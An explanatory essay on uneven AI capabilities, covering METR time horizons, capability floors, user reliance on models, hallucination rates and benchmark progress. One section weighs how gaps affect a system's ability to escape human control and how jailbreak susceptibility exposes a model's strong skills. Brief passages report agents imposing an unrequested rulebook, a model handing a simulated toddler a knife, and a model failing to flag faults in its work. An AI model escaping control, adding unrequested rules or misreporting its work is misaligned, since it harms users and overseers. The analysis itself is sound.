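One of ADeLe's scales is how long a task would take a person, and the team found that it predicted success very well. A simpler measure uses this time alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the testing organisation METR updates from time to time, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and models usually finish much faster.

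To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h / t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software tasks have an average β of about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed on about 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

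Measuring tasks by how long they take people lets us compare very different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did this using public scores on nine existing tests.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in mid-2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
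| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured in a different way | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

The models were improving in computer use about as fast as in software, but were about two years behind. That lag is consistent with a 50-fold gap, which takes between five and six doublings to close, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. The gap may reflect clumsy tools as much as weak abilities. On one computer-use test, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined.

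A horizon isn't meaningful for video because longer videos are hardly any harder for models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of how well the model understands videos. The price of a freelance programming job was similarly unrelated to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

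Newer figures show the same pattern. METR (2026) estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A related model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's software and research tasks, though the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty hours.

By May 2026 those tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6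 months.

The update also tested judgment, with much worse results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are hard to put on the same scale as a working week of programming. The lack of any useful design shows that the models fell short of METR's standard, but not by how much.

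The gaps between domains would remain large even if the measurements contained considerable error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though they hardly affected the doubling times. If errors of that size had lowered the horizon for computer use and raised the one for software, an apparent 40-fold gap would really be about eightfold.

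But a ratio of horizons doesn't show how much harder one domain is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for them. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of other domains, a model could have a horizon 15 times longer in one domain than in another and be only slightly better at it.

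A horizon also doesn't show unevenness within its domain. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Those tasks were similar in length and nearly all in software or related fields, so most of the difference in results must come from something other than length.

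### Capability floors and peaks

A safety evaluator has to know what a model is best at, as well as how good it is at its weakest relevant skills. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on the strongest skills. Morris and colleagues explain that these policies set thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. This makes sense because one very strong skill can be enough to cause serious harm. If a model suddenly became much better at finding flaws in software, its average score across many skills would barely change, but attackers could use it against power grids or banks before anyone had fixed the flaws.

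But many harmful projects need several skills, and then the weakest matters most. Suppose a plan has five steps that each need a different skill, and the model succeeds at each of the first four 95% of the time but at the fifth only 10% of the time. The whole plan works about 8% of the time. Making the model perfect at the first four steps raises this only to 10%. Raising the fifth skill from 10% to 90% makes the plan work 73% of the time, and an evaluator who tested only the model's best skills would miss the change.

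The same example shows why a lower J doesn't make a model safer. Gemini 3 Pro's index fell mainly because the weaker skill caught up, which makes the model more dangerous in the five-step plan. Morris and colleagues say that a higher and smoother floor may signal that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans. They also expect a rising floor to make new peaks more likely, because they think specialised skills are easier to build on broad competence. They give no data for this, and the mixed results of the transfer experiments only partly support it.

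The floor is also hard to measure because it depends on which tests are included. If it is defined as the lowest score in a profile, adding another test can lower it but never raise it, so a long enough list of tests will give every model a very low floor. Most of those weaknesses won't matter to safety. For example, being unable to write in Sapphic metre doesn't make a model less able to hack into a bank. To assess safety, an evaluator has to work out which skills a particular kind of harm requires before testing, then measure the floor across those skills.

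Governments have been quicker to notice the problem than to adopt measures like these. According to Morris and colleagues, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review published by the British government, alludes to the uneven capabilities of AI models and calls for better and broader ways of evaluating their risks.

### Is a narrow expert more dangerous?

Morris and colleagues argue that uneven capabilities could make a system more dangerous in one way and safer in another. A system with superhuman ability in one area and no common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. This is the "Golem problem", named after the clay giant of Jewish legend that follows its orders too literally. But a system with large gaps also can't carry out complicated plans alone. It needs people to do what it can't, which gives them a chance to notice what it is doing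 and stop it.

A narrow expert is clearly more dangerous than a system that is weak at everything. Compared with a system that has the same strengths and no gaps, it is more likely to cause an accident but less likely to escape human control, because escaping would probably take planning, persuasion, technical skill and an understanding of how people will react.

The second argument therefore does favour jagged systems, but its strength depends on who fills the gaps. In the five-step plan, a criminal who can reliably do the fifth step gets nearly all the benefit of the model's other skills. The gap protects against the model acting alone but does almost nothing to prevent misuse. Software can fill gaps too, so evaluators should test both the model on its own and the whole system people will use, including its tools.

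Also, a gap makes a system depend on people only if the system stops when it reaches the gap. Haiku 5.5 brought a simulated toddler a knife without waiting for help, and Mollick's agents never asked whether anyone wanted their rulebook. These are only two cases, but in both the model lacked the skill it needed to notice that something was wrong. So for accidents, I find the Golem argument more convincing. The harm such a system does depends largely on what people have allowed it to do.

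Some weaknesses make a model more dangerous. Morris and colleagues imagine a model that is very good at cyberattacks but poor at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. On a jaggedness profile, that weakness would look like any other low bar, and it would raise J as much as a weakness at visual puzzles. But while being bad at puzzles might hinder an attacker, a model that is easy to jailbreak gives the attacker access to everything it does well.

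## When can people rely on an uneven system?

Most people who give work to a language model have never seen a profile of its strengths and weaknesses, so they decide whether to rely on it by how hard the task looks and how well the model has done so far. Both can mislead them when the profile is jagged, as the experiment that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" showed.

### The consultants' experiment

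*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue without AI, to use OpenAI's GPT-4, or to use GPT-4 after some training in writing prompts.

Of the consultants, 385 developed a new shoe for a neglected market. This involved 18 tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing the market into groups of customers and drafting a press release. In pretests, GPT-4 had done such tasks well from simple prompts. The other 373 had to advise a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential to grow. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the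 notes changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that anyone who simply pasted the materials into GPT-4 would get the wrong brand.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of answers (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of tasks finished | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
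| Brand: how clear and persuasive the argument was (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 improved results on every measure of the shoe task, and consultants who had done worse on the practice task gained most. On the brand case, the two AI groups together were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than the group without AI. Most consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand. Since GPT-4 would have chosen the wrong one by default, they must have guided it, corrected it or done the analysis themselves. Access to GPT-4 reduced the share of correct answers by about a sixth in the untrained group and by more than a quarter in the trained group. The training may have made people rely on GPT-4 too much, although a difference this large between the two AI groups would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

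Wrong answers also became harder to spot. The graders, who did not know which brand was right, found the AI groups' recommendations more persuasive even when those recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would have trusted the AI groups' advice more, even though it was worse.

Only one task in the experiment is of the second kind, and the researchers designed it to make GPT-4 fail, so the experiment can't show how often consultants met such tasks in their real work. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and current models might solve the case easily. The finding that may still apply is that skilled people, working in their own field with their bonuses partly at stake, did not notice when a tool that was good at similar work was failing.

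### Judging a model as if it were a person

People's skills tend to go together. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus, which students learn first, so it is reasonable to infer the second skill from the first. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models.

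In one study, people online estimated how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 test tasks. For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. When people did revise their estimates, they did so predictably. A wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than a right one, and if a model failed an easy question, they tended to expect less of it on a hard one.

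These inferences can fail badly. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, worked out the final positions of the players in a soccer match, then failed on an almost identical problem about the same players. It correctly answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't tell which of two simple actions was clearly wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

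Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the results of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable, matched expectations best when a mistake was no worse than a missed opportunity. It came last for a cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that it is right. That ranking is weak evidence, because the cautious user's scores range only from 0.379 to 0.392. They also come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, for which a program trained on the survey predicted people's confidence. The scores are more informative than the ranking, because a score of about 0.38 means that predicted confidence still averaged around 60% on questions the models got wrong.

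A more capable model can be worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user asks it for nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do single-variable problems too, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds. The first user gets no wrong answers, while a third of the second user's answers are wrong. Vafa and colleagues rate the second model as worse in use because its average error is higher. But its user also gets correct answers to the multivariable problems, so it is worse overall only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

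The study covers no model more capable than GPT-4, and Vafa and colleagues note that expectations may change as people learn more about what models can do. People who have used chatbots for several years may be warier of such inferences, or they may trust the models more after seeing many successes.

### A bridge with uneven spans

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses mathematics to work out when users should rely on an AI system if they don't know where it is weak. The model places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the right answer at certain points and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from each of these points to the next. The true answers drift randomly between the points, so the estimates get worse further from them.

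In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance d from one end is

error = d × (X − d) / X

This is 0.5 in the middle of a 2-metre gap and 2 in the middle of an 8-metre gap. Its average over a whole gap is X/6.

Gans compares the system to a bridge whose pylons are the known points. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the walker considers an average of up to 6 metres safe, an engineer who uses the 5-metre average will approve the bridge even though the walker should not cross it.

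In general, the average gap that a user meets is

average gap × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. On the bridge, the standard deviation is 3 metres, so CV is 0.6 and the result is 5 × 1.36, or 6.8 again. If all the gaps were equal, CV would be zero and the paradox would disappear.

Gans suggests that a company can make the engineer's mistake when it buys an AI system based on its test scores. The company relies on an average that weights every gap equally, while its employees mostly encounter the long ones. However, no real test can sample one question from each gap, because nobody knows where the gaps are. A test that randomly sampled users' own requests would include the long gaps in the right proportion. The paradox is a good reason to ask how a test's makers chose the questions, but nobody can use it to correct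 a published score.

### When blind reliance pays

Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1 to the user, compared with doing without the system, and errors reduce that value:

gain = 1 − error / q

Here q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high for someone brainstorming names for a café and low for someone calculating a drug dose. A user who can't see the gaps has to rely on the system for every task or for none. They should rely on it only if the average gain is at least zero, which means the average error must be no more than q.

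Gans assumes that the known points are scattered at random, with an average of λ per metre. The average gap is then 1/λ. Random scattering produces many short gaps and a few very long ones, with a CV of 1, so the average gap that a user meets is twice as long, 2/λ. The average error within a gap is a sixth of its length, which gives 2/λ ÷ 6 = 1/(3λ). Blind reliance therefore pays only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

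With one known point every 2 metres on average, λ is 0.5 and the average error is 0.67, so a user with a tolerance of 0.5 should not rely on the system. If the user had assumed that the typical gap was 2 metres long, they would have estimated the error at only 0.33 and judged the system good enough.

### What changes when users can see the gaps

A user who knows how reliable the system is on each task can rely on it for some tasks and not others. Gans calls such a user calibrated. Calibration is how closely an answer's stated or believed reliability matches its actual reliability. The table applies this to the bridge, with a tolerance of 1.

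| Where the user relies on the system | Share of tasks | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 100% | −0.13 |
| Only on the short spans | 20% | 0.13 |
| Wherever the error is below 1 | 43% | 0.24 |

The last row includes the first 1.17 metres at each end of the long spans, where the system is still close enough to a known point. The same system harms a user who trusts it blindly but helps one whose trust matches its reliability.

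Gans uses this to work out when a company should require employees to check how reliable the system is before they use an answer. His rule is that checking is worthwhile if it costs less than the difference in gain between calibrated and blind use, which is about 0.38 per task on the bridge. But the company could also choose not to use the system, for a gain of zero, so checking on this bridge is worth at most 0.24 per task.

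The employee may have different incentives. If relying on the system everywhere leaves the company 0.13 worse off per task but saves the employee effort worth 0.2, the employee will want to use it everywhere. The consultants with GPT-4 spent 7 to 12 minutes less on the brand case than those without it. Their bonuses depended partly on the quality of their work, so saving effort can't fully explain their mistakes, but it could matter much more in jobs where nobody checks the results closely.

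### Why the gaps are hard to learn

Users have to find the gaps by checking the system's answers and remembering where it failed. They also learn something about similar tasks from each check, so if tasks differ in only one way, a few checks can cover most of the range. But real tasks differ in subject, length, format and much else. Ten subjects, ten lengths and ten formats make 1,000 combinations, and someone who checks five answers a day would need more than six months to try each one once.

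Gans assumes that users always check the kind of task they are least sure about, and derives an upper limit on how uncertain they can still be after a given number of checks. For one family of irregular maps of reliability, halving this limit takes four times as many checks if tasks vary in one way and about a thousand times as many if they vary in nine. Gans calls the theorem a "speed limit" on learning, but it guarantees a minimum speed. That minimum is low for users whose tasks vary in many ways, though they may learn faster.

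Users who give the system only tasks they already consider safe don't learn how well it does other tasks. Gans calls this an abstention trap. For example, a lawyer who stopped asking chatbots about case law after one invented a case in 2023 might not find out that later models had improved.

To isolate the trap, Gans assumes that a new version of a system is never worse at anything, so what users learned from older versions can at worst make them too cautious. This assumption can fail, as it did when training on mathematics made a Qwen model worse at using software tools. Users may therefore have to recheck some of the tasks they trust a system to do whenever its developer releases a new version.

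### Gaps that follow a pattern

Gans's condition for blind reliance depends on known points being scattered at random, with the same density everywhere. Gans acknowledges that real coverage is uneven and that some regions could stay hard even as a system improves overall. The evidence on language models also points to uneven coverage. They tend to be stronger on tasks that are common in their training data, that a program can check, or that laboratories consider valuable. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found that models from different developers led in different domains of a factual knowledge test. Differences in training explain this more easily than chance does.

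A system's gaps are easier to learn when they follow a pattern. A programmer who knows that coding agents did badly on an unusually organised project can be careful with other unusual projects without testing each one. Such rules work only if they reflect how the system learned. Bhatia's puzzle model failed on boards that were one move from finished. Someone who thought of it as a human player would have expected it to solve them easily, but someone who knew about its training data could have predicted the failure.

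The inspection paradox can also reverse. The walker on the bridge covers every metre equally, but if developers put the most pylons where most people walk, 80% of the traffic might be on the short spans. The average span people walk on would then be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, less than the engineer's 5. Users with ordinary requests may therefore find a system more reliable than its average suggests, while those with unusual work find it less reliable, so neither group can safely judge the system by the other's experience.

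### Checking answers and testing on one's own tasks

A user who can't see the gaps can check each answer instead. Sometimes this removes almost all need for trust. Mathematicians don't have to know how reliable Claude is at number theory to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with it, because several independent programs checked the proof and the Lean and Mathlib communities then certified it in November 2026. In the brand case, by contrast, the only good check was to go back to the spreadsheet and the interviews, which was most of the work. Reading the recommendation carefully would not have been enough, because wrong recommendations could also be well argued.

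Checking tends to be easiest on the tasks where models make the fewest mistakes, because developers can train models with the same programs that check the answers. Checking one important step, such as whether a recommendation takes account of the interviews, may help a user more than a general review of the finished work.

Users can test the system on a sample of their own tasks, which takes less work than checking everything. This also avoids the inspection paradox if they take tasks as they come rather than picking interesting ones, because the sample will then include gaps about as often as their work does. A jaggedness profile can help users decide where to look first, but it can't replace the sample unless its tasks closely resemble theirs.

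Small samples can't rule out rare failures. A system that fails one time in ten has a 4% chance of completing 30 tasks without a failure. To be similarly confident that it fails less than one time in a hundred, a user needs about 300 tasks without a failure. A company that processes thousands of similar invoices can run that many tests, but someone who writes four grant applications a year can't. The result also applies only to the version the user tested.

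### Models that decline when unsure

If a model declined to answer whenever it was likely to be wrong, users could see many of the gaps without looking for them. Ordinary tests discourage this, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" adds nothing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. It covers 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering.

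If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%. A model trained to do well on a test may therefore be too ready to guess when used in a hospital, where wrong answers can do more harm.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) describes the current version and defines a "hallucination rate". This is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. In effect, it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The rates for leading models in autumn 2026 were very different:

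| Model and effort setting | How often it guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

The firm published the figure for Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the figures for Claude and for Carbon at high effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

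Models have improved quickly on this test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In spring 2026 the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, with no loss of accuracy. Developers can therefore reduce a model's guessing without reducing its accuracy. The firm changed the questions in October, so the 51% is not directly comparable with the 59% for the newer Astra.

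A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model's answers reliable, because it doesn't measure how much the model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, 8%. If such a model knew the answers to only 5% of 1,000 questions, it would get 50 right, guess wrongly on 76 and decline the rest, so most of its answers would be wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That means it guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer, but about 87% of the answers it gave were right.

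A model with both broad knowledge and a low hallucination rate would save users a great deal of work. Out of 1,000 questions, Fable answers about 910, and a user who can't accept errors has to check all of those answers to find the 120 or so that are wrong. A model with the same knowledge and a hallucination rate of 4% would get 790 right and about 8 wrong, so many users could skip the checking and look up only the 202 or so questions it left unanswered.

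The rates also depend heavily on the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's own hallucination figure for Astra was 4.2% and later 2%, far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured. All of these tests may also be a poor guide to how a model does on work that has no short factual answer. Fable has the best net score on AA-Omniscience, yet it overlooked the larger faults in its work for Mollick. A user can't count on a model to decline such work or to warn that the result is poor, so someone who knows what good work looks like still has to read the result.

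## Do the gaps close as systems improve?

What users learn about a model's weak spots soon goes out of date. Several of the best-known failures of 2024 and 2025 have shrunk or disappeared. Whether this means jaggedness is temporary depends on what closed each gap. Training a model on thousands of pictures of clocks makes it better at reading clocks, but perhaps at nothing else. If the developer instead improves how the model processes images, many other weaknesses should shrink too, including some that nobody has noticed.

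### Letters and crossing lines

ChatGPT-4o found only two of the three r's in "barrier" in July 2024. The seven models Uzan and Pinter tested in 2025 counted letters correctly 77% of the time on average. By November 2026, Mollick thought the best model's weaknesses were no longer simple errors. These observations show improvement, but they involve different models and questions, so they can't be used to measure how much systems improved.

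The cause of the improvement is also unknown. Current models usually reason before they answer, which lets them spell the word out, and many can run code, which makes counting trivial. "Strawberry" also became so famous that developers had a strong reason to train on it. A test that used random strings of letters and didn't allow code would show how much the models themselves have improved.

It is even less clear whether the gap in counting line crossings has closed. In Toner's example, leading models of 2024 got about half of a set of PhD-level science questions right but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. Newer results on related tasks are mixed. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models turn photographs of apartments into floor plans, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matches people, with a score of 0.586 on a scale where random plans get 0 and perfect ones get 1. In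 Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer questions about scientific images and can run code and inspect the pictures closely. The best score in November was 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same as GPT-6.1 Sol (60% and 59%) but used its tools 3.6 times as often, so using tools more doesn't guarantee a better score. Neither test involves counting crossings.

### Clocks

Models have improved much more at reading analogue clocks. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, describes ClockBench, a test of 180 clock faces that Alek Safar launched in September 2025. Five people read the clocks correctly 89.1% of the time, while the best of eleven models scored 13.3%. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a table from around the end of that year, lists a top score of 39.4%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 50.1% for the following spring,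 and Illingworth gives 66.7% for September 2026, which means models closed about 70% of the gap with people in a year.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain this. In ClockBench's table, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% and the version that reasons at length scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, but GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. These versions may also differ in other ways. ClockBench suggests that the task may require reasoning directly about the picture rather than in words.

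Part of the original weakness at reading clocks probably came from the training data, since advertisements almost always show watches at ten past ten. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that one Qwen model answered "10:10" for 73% of real-world clock images, whatever the clock showed, and GPT-5 did so for more than 20%.

Image generators still had the same habit a year later. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked twenty current models for images of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. They got all three times right in 34% of images when the request gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described where the hands should point. Adding a drawing of a dial to that description raised the figure to 75%.

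In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, Fuego (2026) found three separate faults in two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One is that the models can't reliably tell where a line would go if extended. On a half-circle marked with letters, Opus named the right letter in all 185 trials when the pointer reached the letters, but only about half the time when the pointer stopped short, as an hour hand does. The models also confused a clock's two hands when the hands looked alike, but rarely did so once Fuego coloured them red and blue and told the models which was which.

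Even then, they read 7:45 as 8:45, because the hour hand was close to the 8. Fuego reminded them that the hour is the last number the hand has passed. This fixed some of the errors, but both models then read 1:15 as 12:15 every time. Sonnet's overall score fell from 86% to 82%, and Opus's rose from 76% to 80%.

A program can draw clocks showing any time and label each with the correct answer, so a laboratory could easily train a model on millions of them. Outsiders can't tell whether laboratories did this or the scores rose because models became better at interpreting pictures in general. Pressure gauges would make a good test, since a model trained only on clocks would probably still misread them.

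### The ARC puzzles

Chollet began the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of a secret set. The winner in December 2026 solved 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

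Part of this rise came from software that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers, which raised its score from 31% to 54% but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Training on ARC data probably helped too. Chollet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles. They concluded that its training had included a lot of ARC data, but couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped.

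*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard. Its agents write and test programs that transform the grids, then pass the programs to another agent for revision. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own.

Models improved much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player must discover. In spring 2026, ddxgz reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score, but only in one of two set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. The September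 figures below come from ARC Prize, and the December figures come from Faisal.

| Model | Keeps only its notes | Keeps its reasoning too |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The same two changes had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Longer reasoning helped mainly when the system lost its earlier work. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the first Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% in the other. Much of the apparent weakness therefore came from the software around the model. The models must have improved too, since Astra did far better than GPT-5.5 even with only its notes.

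Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas. Most people don't find such tasks easy, so it may be getting hard to devise puzzles that ordinary people can solve and the best models can't.

These histories are a biased sample, however. Letters, clocks and ARC puzzles became famous as failures, which gave developers a reason to work on them. A weakness that nobody has written about may shrink much more slowly, because developers don't have that reason to work on it.

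### Toner's reasons for expecting gaps to last

Toner, of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in October 2025 that AI might keep improving while remaining bad at important things. She thought this could be true even if AI soon caused great disruption and eventually surpassed people at everything. Her claim was about the order in which abilities arrive and how quickly they do so, and she gave four reasons to expect large differences.

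Some tasks are much easier to check than others. Toner contrasted mathematics and code with business strategy, event planning, and arranging a child's summer camps. METR's tests in November 2026 supported this contrast. Models could finish programming tasks that take a person about a week, but none of their designs for new tests of AI systems was useful. Models have still improved at work that is hard to check, as Fable's newsletter business shows, so we should expect progress on such work to be slower, but not to stop.

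Tasks also differ in how easily someone can give the model the information it needs. A programmer can paste in a whole code base. Toner contrasted this with the job of a colleague who manages grants through several awkward university websites. Some of the guidance is out of date, and the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or call. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of similar work, in which 18 models had to work through nine-hour days with changing duties and company rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%.

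The two leaders show that this gap can narrow quickly. But a simulation contains only the information its designers put in it, and much of what Toner's colleague knows may never have been written down. Better memory helped a lot in ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't supply facts the model never received.

Toner's third reason is that some settings contain people who want the system to fail. Banks and armies face such people, but a scientist using AI for research does not. The ARC results provide little evidence about this, because the games follow fixed rules and nobody changes them to trick the player. Suppose an attack gets past a model's defences once in a thousand tries. An ordinary user might never see a failure, but an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also use better AI as it becomes available. This gap could therefore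 last even if models become much harder to fool, though developers can train models against known attacks.

Physical work is the last of the four. Robots have improved more than many people would have expected, and Astra's 61 successes in 100 attempts with a simulated humanoid would have been surprising for a language model in 2025. The gap is still large, as METR's two-minute horizon for making coffee suggests. Toner also pointed out that some desk work depends on physical experience. A senior scientist can advise a colleague over video about a faulty experiment only because of decades spent building equipment by hand. An AI system could learn some of this from written records and simulations, but nobody knows how much.

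Toner's four reasons are more convincing for jobs than for puzzles. None of them explains why models are bad at reading clocks, a task that is easy to check, needs almost no background information, involves no opponent and requires no body. The same is true of Toner's example of crossing lines. A better explanation for both weaknesses is how models receive pictures and what their training data contain, and developers can change both.

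### The argument that the remaining gaps will close

The simplest reason for optimism is that larger training budgets can improve neglected skills, as happened with logic puzzles in the earlier illustration. But a larger budget won't help a skill that has no weight in the training objective and doesn't improve with practice at other skills.

Developers can also add the missing skills to training one by one. Epoch AI sees no reason in principle why developers couldn't put everything in the training distribution, and notes that laboratories have the money and methods to keep raising all their scores at once. If abilities are separate, though, developers have to pay to improve each one, so progress on all of them depends on continued investment. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues also thought that AI could reliably automate any kind of task if the model had enough relevant knowledge and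 there was a way to check its answers. Building the checks costs money, so they expected work to start with the most valuable problems and spread as costs fell. Developers would then add rare skills of little commercial value last, if they added them at all.

A system that learned on the job would not need its developer to foresee every skill. Frieder's agents learn on the job in a limited way. When they play an ARC-AGI-3 game, they test guesses about the rules with a few moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files for later use. The network gets no training on the test games, yet the system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. In Blueprint-Bench 2, agents carry a notepad from one apartment to the next, so they can use what they learned from earlier floor plans.

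Learning of this kind could fill gaps specific to one workplace, such as the grant websites in Toner's example. But a player in a game finds out whether a move worked, while an employee who writes a dull report may never hear that it was dull. A model in the same position would have nothing useful to put in its notes, and could even record a wrong lesson and follow it from then on. It is also easier to write notes about facts and procedures than about taste.

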